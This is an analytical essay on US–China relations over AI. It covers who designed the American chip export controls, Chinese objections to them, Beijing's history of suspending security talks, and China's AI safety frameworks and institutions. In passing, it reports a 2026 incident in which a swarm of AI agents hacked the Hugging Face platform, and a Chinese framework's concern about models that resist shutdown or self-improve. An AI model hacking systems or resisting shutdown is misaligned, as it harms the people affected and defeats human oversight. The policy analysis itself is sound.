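Noah Berman and Eliot Chen interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for a 2025 Wire China history of the export controls. They trace the ideas largely to two organizations. One was the NSCAI, where Chris McGuire led research and which recommended export controls to Congress in 2021. The other was CSET, then under Jason Matheny, where Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to control the flow of chips and chipmaking machines to China.

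By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration. As early as the presidential transition, they had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking machines, and Jake Sullivan backed them. They then extended the plan to AI chips themselves. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. A former Commerce official said the team took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

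This is stronger evidence of the researchers' influence than their job titles, because it connects proposals they made outside government with a policy they wrote inside it. But it does not show that they were the only cause. Trump's first administration had already put Huawei on the Entity List, and found that suppliers could keep selling to the company from outside the United States. It responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which let it stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips. The administration also listed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines. McGuire credited that administration with showing that Washington had "the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

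### Weapons, AGI and Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mainly military reasons for the 2022 rules. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and watch its own citizens. Its explanation mentions China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 but does not mention AGI.

CSIS explains why officials with a military aim would apply export controls to all of China. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but one of them, the National University of Defense Technology, kept building leading machines with the banned processors, which shell companies bought on the military's behalf. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", meant to give its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. Paul Triolo objects in The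 Cairo Review that the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no military links. He may be right about the companies, but the Intel case suggests that American officials had no reliable way to allow sales to them without also supplying the military.

Sullivan gave a broader reason three weeks before the rules appeared, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech at a conference of Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. He said that Washington had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but that for advanced processors and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." A government that only wanted to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons would not need the largest possible lead, so this is good evidence that race thinking helped shape the policy.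 That race was in chips, however. Sullivan mentioned AI only as one of several computing technologies, gave biotechnology and clean energy similar importance, and never referred to AGI.

The case that AGI motivated the controls is weaker. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that the controls were "reportedly motivated in part by the goal of securing an AGI lead". Triolo goes further and attributes them to a theory that computing power would decide who reached AGI first. But Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and Berman and Chen describe the aim as protecting America's lead in AI. Some of the designers may have been thinking about AGI, since Matheny had studied existential risk, but the policy had enough other justifications to win support from people who were not. Fear of losing a race to AGI is a more plausible motive for the later rules, especially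 the AI Diffusion Rule.

Taiwan mainly affected the timing of the export controls. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island on 2 August 2022, China fired missiles into the surrounding waters and sent almost 200 aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone within a week. A former official told The Wire China that this reaction created an "enabling environment" for controls that were already well advanced. Later that month, the administration told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its two best AI chips to China. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the more powerful of the two, the H100, which was about to enter full production.

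### Two ways the controls fit the argument

Export controls may have caused Chinese reluctance independently of race framing, or race framing may have caused it by leading to the controls. The motives for the controls were mixed, so both explanations are probably partly true. The framing's effect through the controls depends on how likely similar controls would have been without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement on shared testing would have had a 40 per cent chance without the controls and has a 20 per cent chance with them. If there was a 70 per cent chance of similar controls without the framing, the chance of agreement without the framing would have been 26 per cent (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40). The controls would then have lowered the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points, but the framing by only six. If the chance of similar controls without the framing was just 10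 per cent, the framing would have lowered the chance of agreement by 18 points.

Trump's first-term measures suggest that some restrictions on Chinese chipmaking would have come without race framing. But the ban on selling AI chips to the entire country surprised even specialists, and one semiconductor analyst called it "a strangling". Race framing probably contributed more to the breadth of the controls than to their existence.

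The researchers' responsibility does not depend entirely on this question. If military worries alone produced the controls, the researchers did not rule out cooperation by describing a race, but they would still have helped design the policy that Chinese negotiators complained about. The evidence linking them to the controls is stronger than the evidence that their description of AI changed anyone's behaviour in Beijing.

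### What Chinese officials and experts objected to

In its official account of the Geneva meeting, China objects to American actions. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) adds comments from Chinese scholars, who were freer to discuss American attitudes. The table compares these statements with two from November 2026, when the United States tightened its export controls again. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) is the source of one, and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) is the source of the other.

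| Speaker | Objection to American actions | Objection to American framing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese delegation, May 2024 | "Restrictions and suppression" in AI | None in the official summary |
| Li Haidong, China Foreign Affairs University, May 2024 | Suppressing China's development | A tendency to "weaponize AI" |
| Lü Xiang, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, May 2024 | Strict restrictions on key AI technologies | Treating AI as a crucial area of strategic competition |
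| Foreign ministry, November 2026 | Economic coercion and interference in trade with other countries | Stretching the idea of national security too far |
| Commerce ministry, November 2026 | Abuse of export controls | Stretching the idea of national security too far |

Every speaker objected to what Washington did, and most also objected to the thinking behind it. Lü argued that the United States distrusted Chinese development and imposed the restrictions because it saw AI as strategic competition. This matches the critics' view that the framing had its effect through the controls. The ministries accused Washington of using claims of a national security threat to justify exceptional measures, which is close to a complaint about securitization. None of these speakers complained about American talk of AGI or of winning a race to it.

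These statements are an uncertain guide to motives. China wanted the chips, and it had more to gain from complaining about the controls, which might then be relaxed, than from complaining about speeches. The ministries use similar phrases about many American trade measures. Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper that chooses which scholars to quote, and Lü was describing Americans' motives, of which he had no special knowledge. A rare objection to the rhetoric itself came from the Chinese participant in Shanghai who blamed the White House's 2025 AI plan for making life hard for advocates of guardrails.

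Still, if rhetoric had been the main obstacle in Geneva, the Chinese delegation would probably have mentioned it. The official complaint fits the recollections of American participants, who said the Chinese soon turned the conversation to export controls.

The choice of American negotiators made it harder to keep AI risk separate from export controls. Chhabra, one of the American co-chairs, had spent years restricting China's access to chips. Global Times listed him without comment, so there is no sign that his presence caused offence. He knew which restrictions mattered most, so in principle he was well placed to negotiate over them, but Washington had already ruled that out.

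### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a prominent research institute, to the Entity List. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that this "further complicated" cooperation between the US and China. A listing restricts exports, but American scientists could still meet the academy's researchers. Shared testing is more likely to be affected, because an American organisation might need a licence to send the academy controlled software or technology. Cautious lawyers may also discourage contacts that the rules allow.

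A committee drawn from several departments decides who goes on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it needs only a majority to add an organisation but must be unanimous to remove one. A later administration that wanted to work with the academy would therefore need every department on the committee to agree to remove it. The academy was listed under Trump, after the CSET alumni had left the White House, so they are not directly responsible for the listing.

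### Looser controls, then tighter ones

Chip policy changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 while American leaders kept describing AI as a race. This allows a rough test of whether the controls were the main obstacle. If they were, talks should have become easier when Washington relaxed them and harder when it tightened them.

| Date | Chip policy | AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington bans sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which complied with earlier rules | No official AI talks |
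| May 2025 | Washington drops the AI Diffusion Rule but restricts chip design software | No official AI talks |
| July–August 2025 | It lifts the software restrictions, and allows H20 sales in return for a 15 per cent cut | No official AI talks |
| December 2025 | Trump decides to allow sales of the more powerful H200 | No official AI talks |
| May 2026 | – | Trump and Xi agree to start a dialogue |
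| September 2026 | Chips with licences are still not reaching China | The two leaders agree to set up a safety channel |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts China's use of chips in other countries | They agree that humans should take part in military AI decisions |

The sequence up to May 2026 fits the view that export controls mattered more than rhetoric. Talks resumed after Washington relaxed its export policy, even though the White House had published its plan for "global dominance" in AI in July 2025. But at least nine months separated the H20 decision from the agreement to talk, and the two governments were also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that licensed chips were still not shipping in September 2026. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the two leaders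 agreed on the channel that month anyway.

The November rule is a harder test of the view that controls prevent cooperation. The Commerce Department issued it on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported that it would hurt Chinese companies that train their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its terms. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them. The rule also requires licences for most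 shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials saw a high risk of diversion to China.

The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Trump and Xi still met that week, and four days after the rule appeared, AsiaOne reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of their agreement on military AI. The new controls therefore did not stop China from agreeing to a general principle. They may still affect more demanding agreements, and a rule issued on the day of departure came too late to affect most of the summit preparation.

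Its timing may have had little to do with AI diplomacy. The United States was investigating whether the Singapore company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and members of Congress wanted tougher rules. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the administration was holding back controls to protect relations with China, while controls were also hindering those relations.

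The rule's official title refers to "American super intelligence technology". The wording is only weak evidence that fear of losing a race to AGI had entered the export rules, because, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Bargaining power and time

One defence of the controls is that they made Beijing more willing to negotiate by giving Washington something to offer that China wanted. Events in 2025 partly support this. Washington restricted exports of chip design software to China in May, after China suspended some rare earth exports, and lifted the restriction in July when China agreed to resume some sales. Controls can therefore win concessions, but this concession was a supply of minerals rather than cooperation on AI risk, and China had bargaining power of its own.

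No administration appears to have made a comparable trade for AI safety. Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation", but China has little reason to make an offer if the United States refuses to discuss them. Trading the controls can also increase distrust. Matt Axelrod, who enforced them under Biden, noted that China had long accused the United States of using export controls for economic advantage, and that Washington had always denied it. Once Trump started to trade them, that denial became harder to believe, and Chinese officials had more reason to suspect that American warnings about AI risk were also a negotiating tactic.

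The other defence of the controls is that they gained time by slowing China down. When they began, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had only just started mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, eight years after Intel. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, estimated that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power.

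It is less clear how long the controls delayed China. Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking machines before the ban, and later rented computing power abroad. DeepSeek produced advanced models despite the restrictions. The controls also gave Chinese chip designers customers they had struggled to win from Nvidia, which had about 95 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2022. Gina Raimondo, who had strengthened the controls as Biden's commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand".

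Extra time reduces AI risk only if someone uses it to make systems safer or to negotiate. Gaining that time could also make the most demanding agreements harder to reach. If a verified limit on computing power let American companies keep the chips they already had, Beijing would see it as a way to make China's disadvantage permanent. A limit strict enough to hold back the leading American companies might appeal to China more, but it would require Washington to give up part of the lead that Sullivan wanted to make as large as possible.

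## China's own conduct in security talks

Chinese leaders were declining security contacts with Washington long before the chip controls. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach Chinese leaders in 1999, after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. When a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance plane in 2001, President George W. Bush tried twelve times to speak to his counterpart and failed, according to Michael Green, one of Bush's Asia advisers at the time, in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

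This history supports an alternative to the critics' third premise. If Beijing treats security talks as a favour it can withdraw whenever Washington offends it, AI talks would have been fragile however Americans described the technology. Most of the evidence is four refusals between 2022 and 2024.

| Date | What Beijing did | Reason it gave | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Cancelled three military channels and suspended five other kinds of cooperation | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Military contacts, crime, migration, drugs, climate |
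| February 2023 | Declined a call from the US defence secretary | The shooting down of a Chinese balloon | A military incident |
| July 2024 | Halted nuclear arms-control talks | US arms sales to Taiwan | Nuclear weapons |
| September 2024 | Declined to endorse a text on military AI in Seoul | None | Military AI |

### Channels cut and restored

On 5 August 2022, two days after Pelosi left Taiwan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) published *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*. China cancelled talks between regional commanders, policy talks between defence officials and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on migrants, drugs, criminal cases and transnational crime. AI was not on the list, but the two governments had no AI talks to suspend.

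In November 2022 Biden and Xi agreed to resume some of these dialogues. On 4 February 2023, American jets shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined, according to a Pentagon statement reported by CNN (2023). The Chinese defence ministry gave the shootdown as its reason, saying that Washington's use of force against a civilian airship "did not create the due atmosphere" for a conversation, as Mo (2023) reported in *China rejects US call for phone talks*.

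The military channels reopened after the Woodside summit in November 2023. The two countries' top generals spoke by video on 21 December, and defence officials met at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024. Kuramitsu (*China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*, 2024) notes that the Pentagon meeting was the officials' first formal meeting in person since January 2020. Part of the gap therefore came before Pelosi's trip, so Beijing cannot have meant all of it as punishment for the trip.

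In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment writes that Beijing has long withheld defence contacts to show displeasure, then offered to restore them as a "concession" in exchange for something else. The military channels that Biden regained at Woodside had all existed before. He and Xi also agreed on AI talks at that summit, and the Chinese statement listed AI alongside fields such as counter-narcotics, where Beijing had suspended cooperation the year before. This makes it more plausible that Chinese officials saw the AI dialogue as another contact they could suspend.

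On 17 July 2024 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China would hold off on another round of nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The first round, in Washington on 6 November 2023, had been the two countries' first discussion of nuclear arms control in nearly five years. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four sales that Washington had approved since that round, worth a little over $1 billion in total. The State Department replied that linking arms control to the Taiwan sales increased the risk of an arms race.

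### Secrecy and the weaker side

Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, attributes China's behaviour to its position as the weaker nuclear power. In *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025), he argues that China's arms-control tradition puts military capability ahead of reassurance and depends on a high level of secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, each worried that the other might strike first out of fear, so both gained from hotlines and missile launch notices, as Lawfare recounts.

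China had about 500 warheads in January 2024, against 3,708 in the American arsenal, by an estimate that RSIS cites. To deter an attack, the country with fewer weapons must make sure that some of them survive a first strike, and an enemy who doesn't know where they are cannot count on destroying them all. If both countries published the locations of their missiles, the United States would lose little, while China might lose its ability to retaliate. Chinese suspicion of arms control also has older roots. Beijing once dismissed the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests as a "big fraud" meant to preserve other countries' nuclear monopoly, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*

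In a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office restated the government's position that transparency must be voluntary and that transparency "in intentions and policies" matters most at present. In practice, China offers declarations, such as its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, instead of information about its forces. If it took the same approach to AI, it would readily sign joint statements but resist shared testing, which roughly matches what had happened by the end of 2024.

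Wu's explanation fits AI less well than missiles. A Chinese laboratory that disclosed its test results might reveal how far behind it was, but this would not expose China to a disarming attack. Wu also expects the tradition to come under pressure as China's arsenal grows. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, takes Wu to mean that a China more confident in its arsenal might engage on risk reduction. If the same is true of AI, China would become more open as it caught up, and the American policy of keeping the largest possible lead would make China more secretive.

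China has also accepted limits on its secrecy under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a multilateral treaty that applies the same rules to the United States. By the end of 2024, international inspectors had visited Chinese sites 701 times under the convention, more than in any other member country, and 508 of those visits were to civilian industrial plants. These figures come from the white paper, and the Chinese government had an interest in publicizing them, but they are still evidence that China does not refuse intrusive checks on principle.

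### Why the phone goes unanswered

Hotlines raise a separate problem, since answering a call reveals no military secrets. Under a 2008 agreement, either government can request a call, and the other may take 48 hours or more to respond. David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, told AP (2023) that Chinese staff would answer test calls and holiday greetings, but when the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and "nothing would happen".

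Former officials disagree about the reason for China's silence. Green says the Chinese military doesn't want to make American patrols near its coast any safer, because it wants the patrols to stop. On this view, a hotline lets Washington provoke China and then avoid the consequences by talking. Victor Cha of CSIS puts more weight on bureaucracy, saying that no Chinese officer wants to take bad news to the top. Clear procedures and named contacts could help if Cha is right, but they would make little difference if the silence is deliberate, as Green suggests.

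Chinese policy documents support Green's explanation. In the white paper, Beijing prioritises preventing crises over managing them and condemns the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. Rust notes that American officials usually expect guardrails to improve relations, whereas Chinese officials want better relations first.

Green's explanation would not apply to every AI incident. If criminals used a stolen model against banks in both countries, either government could answer a call without excusing a provocation. But in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If they had hacked a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing might well have seen an American call as an attempt to avoid blame. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that for an AI notification system to work, the two governments would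 only have to acknowledge that both were vulnerable, not trust each other. That acknowledgement may be enough to set up a system, but the 2008 line shows that an agreed channel can still go unused.

### Three texts on military AI

The Seoul refusal is the episode most relevant to AI. In February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a "call to action" at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. Wei refused Austin's call that same month, so a quarrel between the two militaries did not stop Beijing from supporting a text on military AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries including the United States endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". About 30 attending countries, including China, India and Israel, did not.

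The Seoul text, the *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024), was more demanding than the one from The Hague. It called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Informing" could cover the warning systems leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. The Lima sentence, agreed two months later, covers only the decision to use the weapons. China could therefore reject the Seoul language and accept the Lima sentence without changing its position, which makes the Lima agreement weaker evidence of a shift.

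China did not explain its refusal. When reporters asked, a foreign ministry spokeswoman pointed to Xi's governance proposals and promised that China would stay constructive, according to Fox News (2024). Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute told the channel that China is wary of any agreement it did not help to design. *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024) reports that some observers suspect Beijing wanted to compete with the United States in military AI without restrictions. It adds that China prefers agreements made at the United Nations to those it thinks the West dominates.

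China's motive is unlikely to have been an objection to human control itself, because the white paper commits China to keeping all relevant weapons systems under human control. The Blueprint also calls for keeping "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, which Chinese officials could have read as a defence of export controls. Nobody in Beijing is on record as giving that reason.

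Russia may also have influenced China's conduct. The organisers left Russia out of Seoul because it had invaded Ukraine, and Sullivan believes China disliked agreeing with the United States on nuclear language that Russia opposed. When China halted the nuclear talks in July 2024, the United States accused it of following Russia's lead, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). But China endorsed the text from The Hague about a year after the invasion, so loyalty to Russia cannot have ruled out every such document.

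Washington's record has since become more like Beijing's. Neither government endorsed the document from the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) adds that every nuclear-armed state either voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. Reluctance to accept outside rules on nuclear command seems common among these states.

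### China's own proposals

In October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which his spokeswoman cited after Seoul. In it, China called for work at the UN towards an international body to govern AI and for a larger voice for developing countries. China also asked all governments to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, and opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers. In July 2025, days after the White House published its plan for dominance in AI, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

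People who think these proposals are sincere can point to their consistency. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements since 2017 in which China offered to work with others, including a July 2026 speech in which Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute worried about superintelligence, chose these statements to show that China was willing, so they are little help in judging how often Beijing refused. The proposals also had a small practical success. In Lima, Biden and Xi used nearly the same phrase about military AI as the Chinese text, which seems to have supplied language that an American president could accept.

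The strategic reading is that China wants to write the rules. At the UN, it can win support from developing countries that resent American restrictions, and an organisation in Shanghai would give it the advantages of a host. The initiative's criticism of technological barriers came in the same month that Washington tightened its chip controls. Thorbecke (2026) says in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Beijing regards the power to write rules as geopolitical leverage. China also has a defensive reason to build its own forum, since it was not a member of the American-convened network of AI safety institutes.

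The two readings are compatible, because a government can fear losing control of AI and also want the credit for preventing it. Neither proposal is strong evidence of that fear, since China would give up nothing by hosting an organisation or calling for a UN body. A clearer test would be whether China accepted rules from either body that restricted its own companies.

Which officials speak for Beijing also matters. Matt Sheehan notes in the Carnegie commentary that the internet regulator led the drafting of the initiative, while the science ministry led the delegation to Bletchley two weeks later. He advised Washington to keep track of what each could deliver. One agency's refusal may therefore not show what another would have agreed to.

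China preferred to work through the UN, but it also dealt directly with the United States, going to Geneva for talks and agreeing to the Lima sentence. Its preference for the UN made it a difficult partner in smaller groups. In the white paper, the government says that rules written by blocs of countries "cannot replace universally accepted international norms".

### The containment warning

The most explicit Chinese statement of distrust came in 2026, before the planned September summit in Washington. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, as Thorbecke reports. It also said that before any "substantive" discussion, Washington had to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's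 *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

The warning fits Xi's July speech, which called for human control of AI and opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Washington had justified blacklists and chip controls on national security grounds, and Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials feared that AI safety would be the next justification. If so, American policy had made an offer of safety talks look like a pretext for more restrictions, which is close to what the critics' third premise requires.

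The post is weak evidence that Beijing meant to refuse talks. A government can use an affiliated account to float a tough position without having to defend it, and the post, which came just before a summit, may have been an opening bargaining position. Three weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and said the AI dialogue was established. There is no sign that the United States had met the condition.

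### How much Beijing was reacting

Every suspension followed a US action. Pelosi went to Taiwan over strong Chinese objections, American jets shot down the balloon, and Washington approved the arms sales. The United States also cut contact itself when it cancelled Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing because of the balloon. It kept sanctions on Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, who did no more than shake hands with Austin at a conference in June 2023. The Pentagon said the sanctions did not prevent talks, but a Chinese minister could reasonably take them as an insult.

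Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists extends this reply to the nuclear talks in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024). He notes that Lin complained of American behaviour beyond the arms sales, and thinks Lin also meant "strategic competition", the policy under which Washington had imposed tariffs and restricted China's access to technology. One Chinese arms-control expert told the organisation that the United States "has completed its domestic mobilization against China". If Kulacki is right, rivalry over technology helped to halt the nuclear talks, and race framing may have done some damage outside AI. But the arms sales were the only specific behaviour Lin named, and Kulacki infers the rest from the general state of relations.

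American conduct angered Beijing and triggered the suspensions, but China chose to punish Washington by cutting contacts meant to reduce risk. It could have answered Pelosi's visit with the military exercises alone. By also stopping talks on safety at sea, it made an accident more dangerous for its own forces. The Soviet Union and the United States kept their hotline through worse quarrels, and in 2023 Washington still told Moscow in advance about Biden's trip to Kyiv to avoid a clash.

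Only the Seoul refusal and the Yuyuan Tantian post concerned AI. The Seoul text was non-binding and dozens of countries declined it, while the post came before an agreement to keep talking. Neither shows Beijing turning down an American offer on AI risk. In 2024, China kept AI talks separate from its other disputes with the United States. The Geneva meeting went ahead in May despite the arms sales, and six weeks after halting the nuclear talks, China agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks.

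The other episodes weaken the critics' case because they had nothing to do with AI. Chinese leaders refused military telephone calls that nobody had presented to them as part of a race to AGI. The climate talks are the closest comparison to an AI dialogue, since they also dealt with a shared danger and had no military content. Beijing suspended them over Taiwan in August 2022, and Biden and Xi agreed to resume them about three months later, whereas the military channels stayed closed until after the Woodside summit. An AI dialogue that had begun in early 2022 would probably have stopped too, for a few months if Beijing had treated it like the climate talks, or for more than a year if it had treated it like military contacts.

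That would have delayed cooperation without ruling it out, and the harm would have depended on the kind of agreement. A joint statement would still stand after a year without talks, but an incident channel is useless if one side stops answering during a crisis. A verified limit on development would be at serious risk of failing if China treated inspections as it treated military talks. China's record with chemical weapons inspectors suggests that it might not.

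## What China's AI safety institutions show about its concern

An agreement on AI risk was possible only if the Chinese government was worried enough to give something up for it. If Beijing never shared the concern, the critics' fourth premise is false, because there was no agreement for race framing to prevent. China's domestic rules, institutions and companies are better evidence of Beijing's concern than its signatures on joint statements, which required it to give up almost nothing.

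### Telling concern from diplomacy

An action is much stronger evidence that a government is worried if an unworried government would probably not take it. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Beijing is or isn't seriously worried about an AI catastrophe, and Beijing then signs a vague declaration. To use invented numbers, a worried government might sign nine times in ten, and an unworried one that wanted a say in the rules might sign eight times in ten. The signature should then raise the observer's estimate of the chance that Beijing is worried from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

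An order delaying a leading company's best model until it passed safety tests would be much stronger evidence of concern. Suppose a worried government would give that order 40 per cent of the time and an unworried one 5 per cent of the time. The estimated probability that the government is worried should then rise from 50 to 89 per cent (0.4 ÷ 0.45) if the order came. If no order came, it should fall only to 39 per cent, because even a worried government would often avoid such a drastic step.

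Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, concluded that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework was mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, which makes it likelier to reflect what officials believe. The official English translation suggested a foreign audience, but the sponsors released the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Sheehan and Singer also thought the framework laid no groundwork for a specific international agreement, so even if officials are worried about AI risks, they may prefer to deal with them without other countries.

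The table lists the main measures. TC260 is China's main cybersecurity standards committee, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator that oversees it.

| Date | Measure and sponsor | Legal force | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Generative AI rules, from the CAC and other agencies | Binding on services for the public | Not covered |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision, from the Communist Party leadership | Directs officials, but sets no rules for companies | A call for AI safety oversight |
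| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, from TC260 | None | Weapons misuse and loss of control, briefly |
| December 2024 | Safety commitments by 17 companies, through an industry alliance | Voluntary | General promises to test models |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), from leading research institutions | No regulatory power | Catastrophic risks are part of its work |
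| April 2025 | Politburo study session, led by Xi | Political direction | A call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| July 2025 | Frontier risk framework, from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Voluntary | Danger thresholds for misuse and loss of control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0, from TC260 | None | Weapons knowledge and loss of control, in more detail |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0, from TC260 | None | Self-improving AI, and models that resist shutdown |

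### Binding rules on content, guidance on catastrophe

Only the 2023 rules impose legal duties on companies, and they have little to do with catastrophic risk. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and treat privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

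The rules made Chinese companies build filters and wait for approval while they were trying to catch up with OpenAI. Beijing was evidently willing to slow its own industry to protect its political control, but it has not made a similar sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe. This is the sceptics' best evidence, because it shows that the government had the means to act.

Later rules fit the same pattern. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the CAC did not rush to issue more binding law after the generative AI rules, and that academic governance debates seemed to have little influence on policy. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. When regulators did issue new binding rules in 2026, they banned AI partners for minors,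 Concordia AI reported in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

In Beijing's defence, Congress had also passed no law on catastrophic AI risk by 2025, so Washington would look unconcerned by the same test. Chinese guidance also often turns into rules faster than American guidance does. Four months after releasing Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and within a year some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Labelling is hardly a precaution against catastrophe, but guidance on other risks could become rules in the same way.

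### What "safety" means in Chinese documents

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of runaway systems, hackers, or criticism of the party. Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that party leaders' calls for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI had for years seemed to concern national security and sovereign control over the technology.

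Sheehan interpreted the Third Plenum decision's call for AI safety oversight by looking at where it appears. The decision is a blueprint for economic and social policy that party leaders produce about every five years. The call is in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, while AI-generated content is in another section. So the leaders probably meant large-scale threats to the public, though not necessarily the ones that worry American researchers. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and international relations, while a later article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

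The ambiguity persists in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which lists export controls by "individual countries" as a safety risk because they threaten the supply of chips and software. It also lists models that output illegal information as a risk. An American negotiator who proposed to discuss every risk in the document would therefore have to discuss US export controls on chips.

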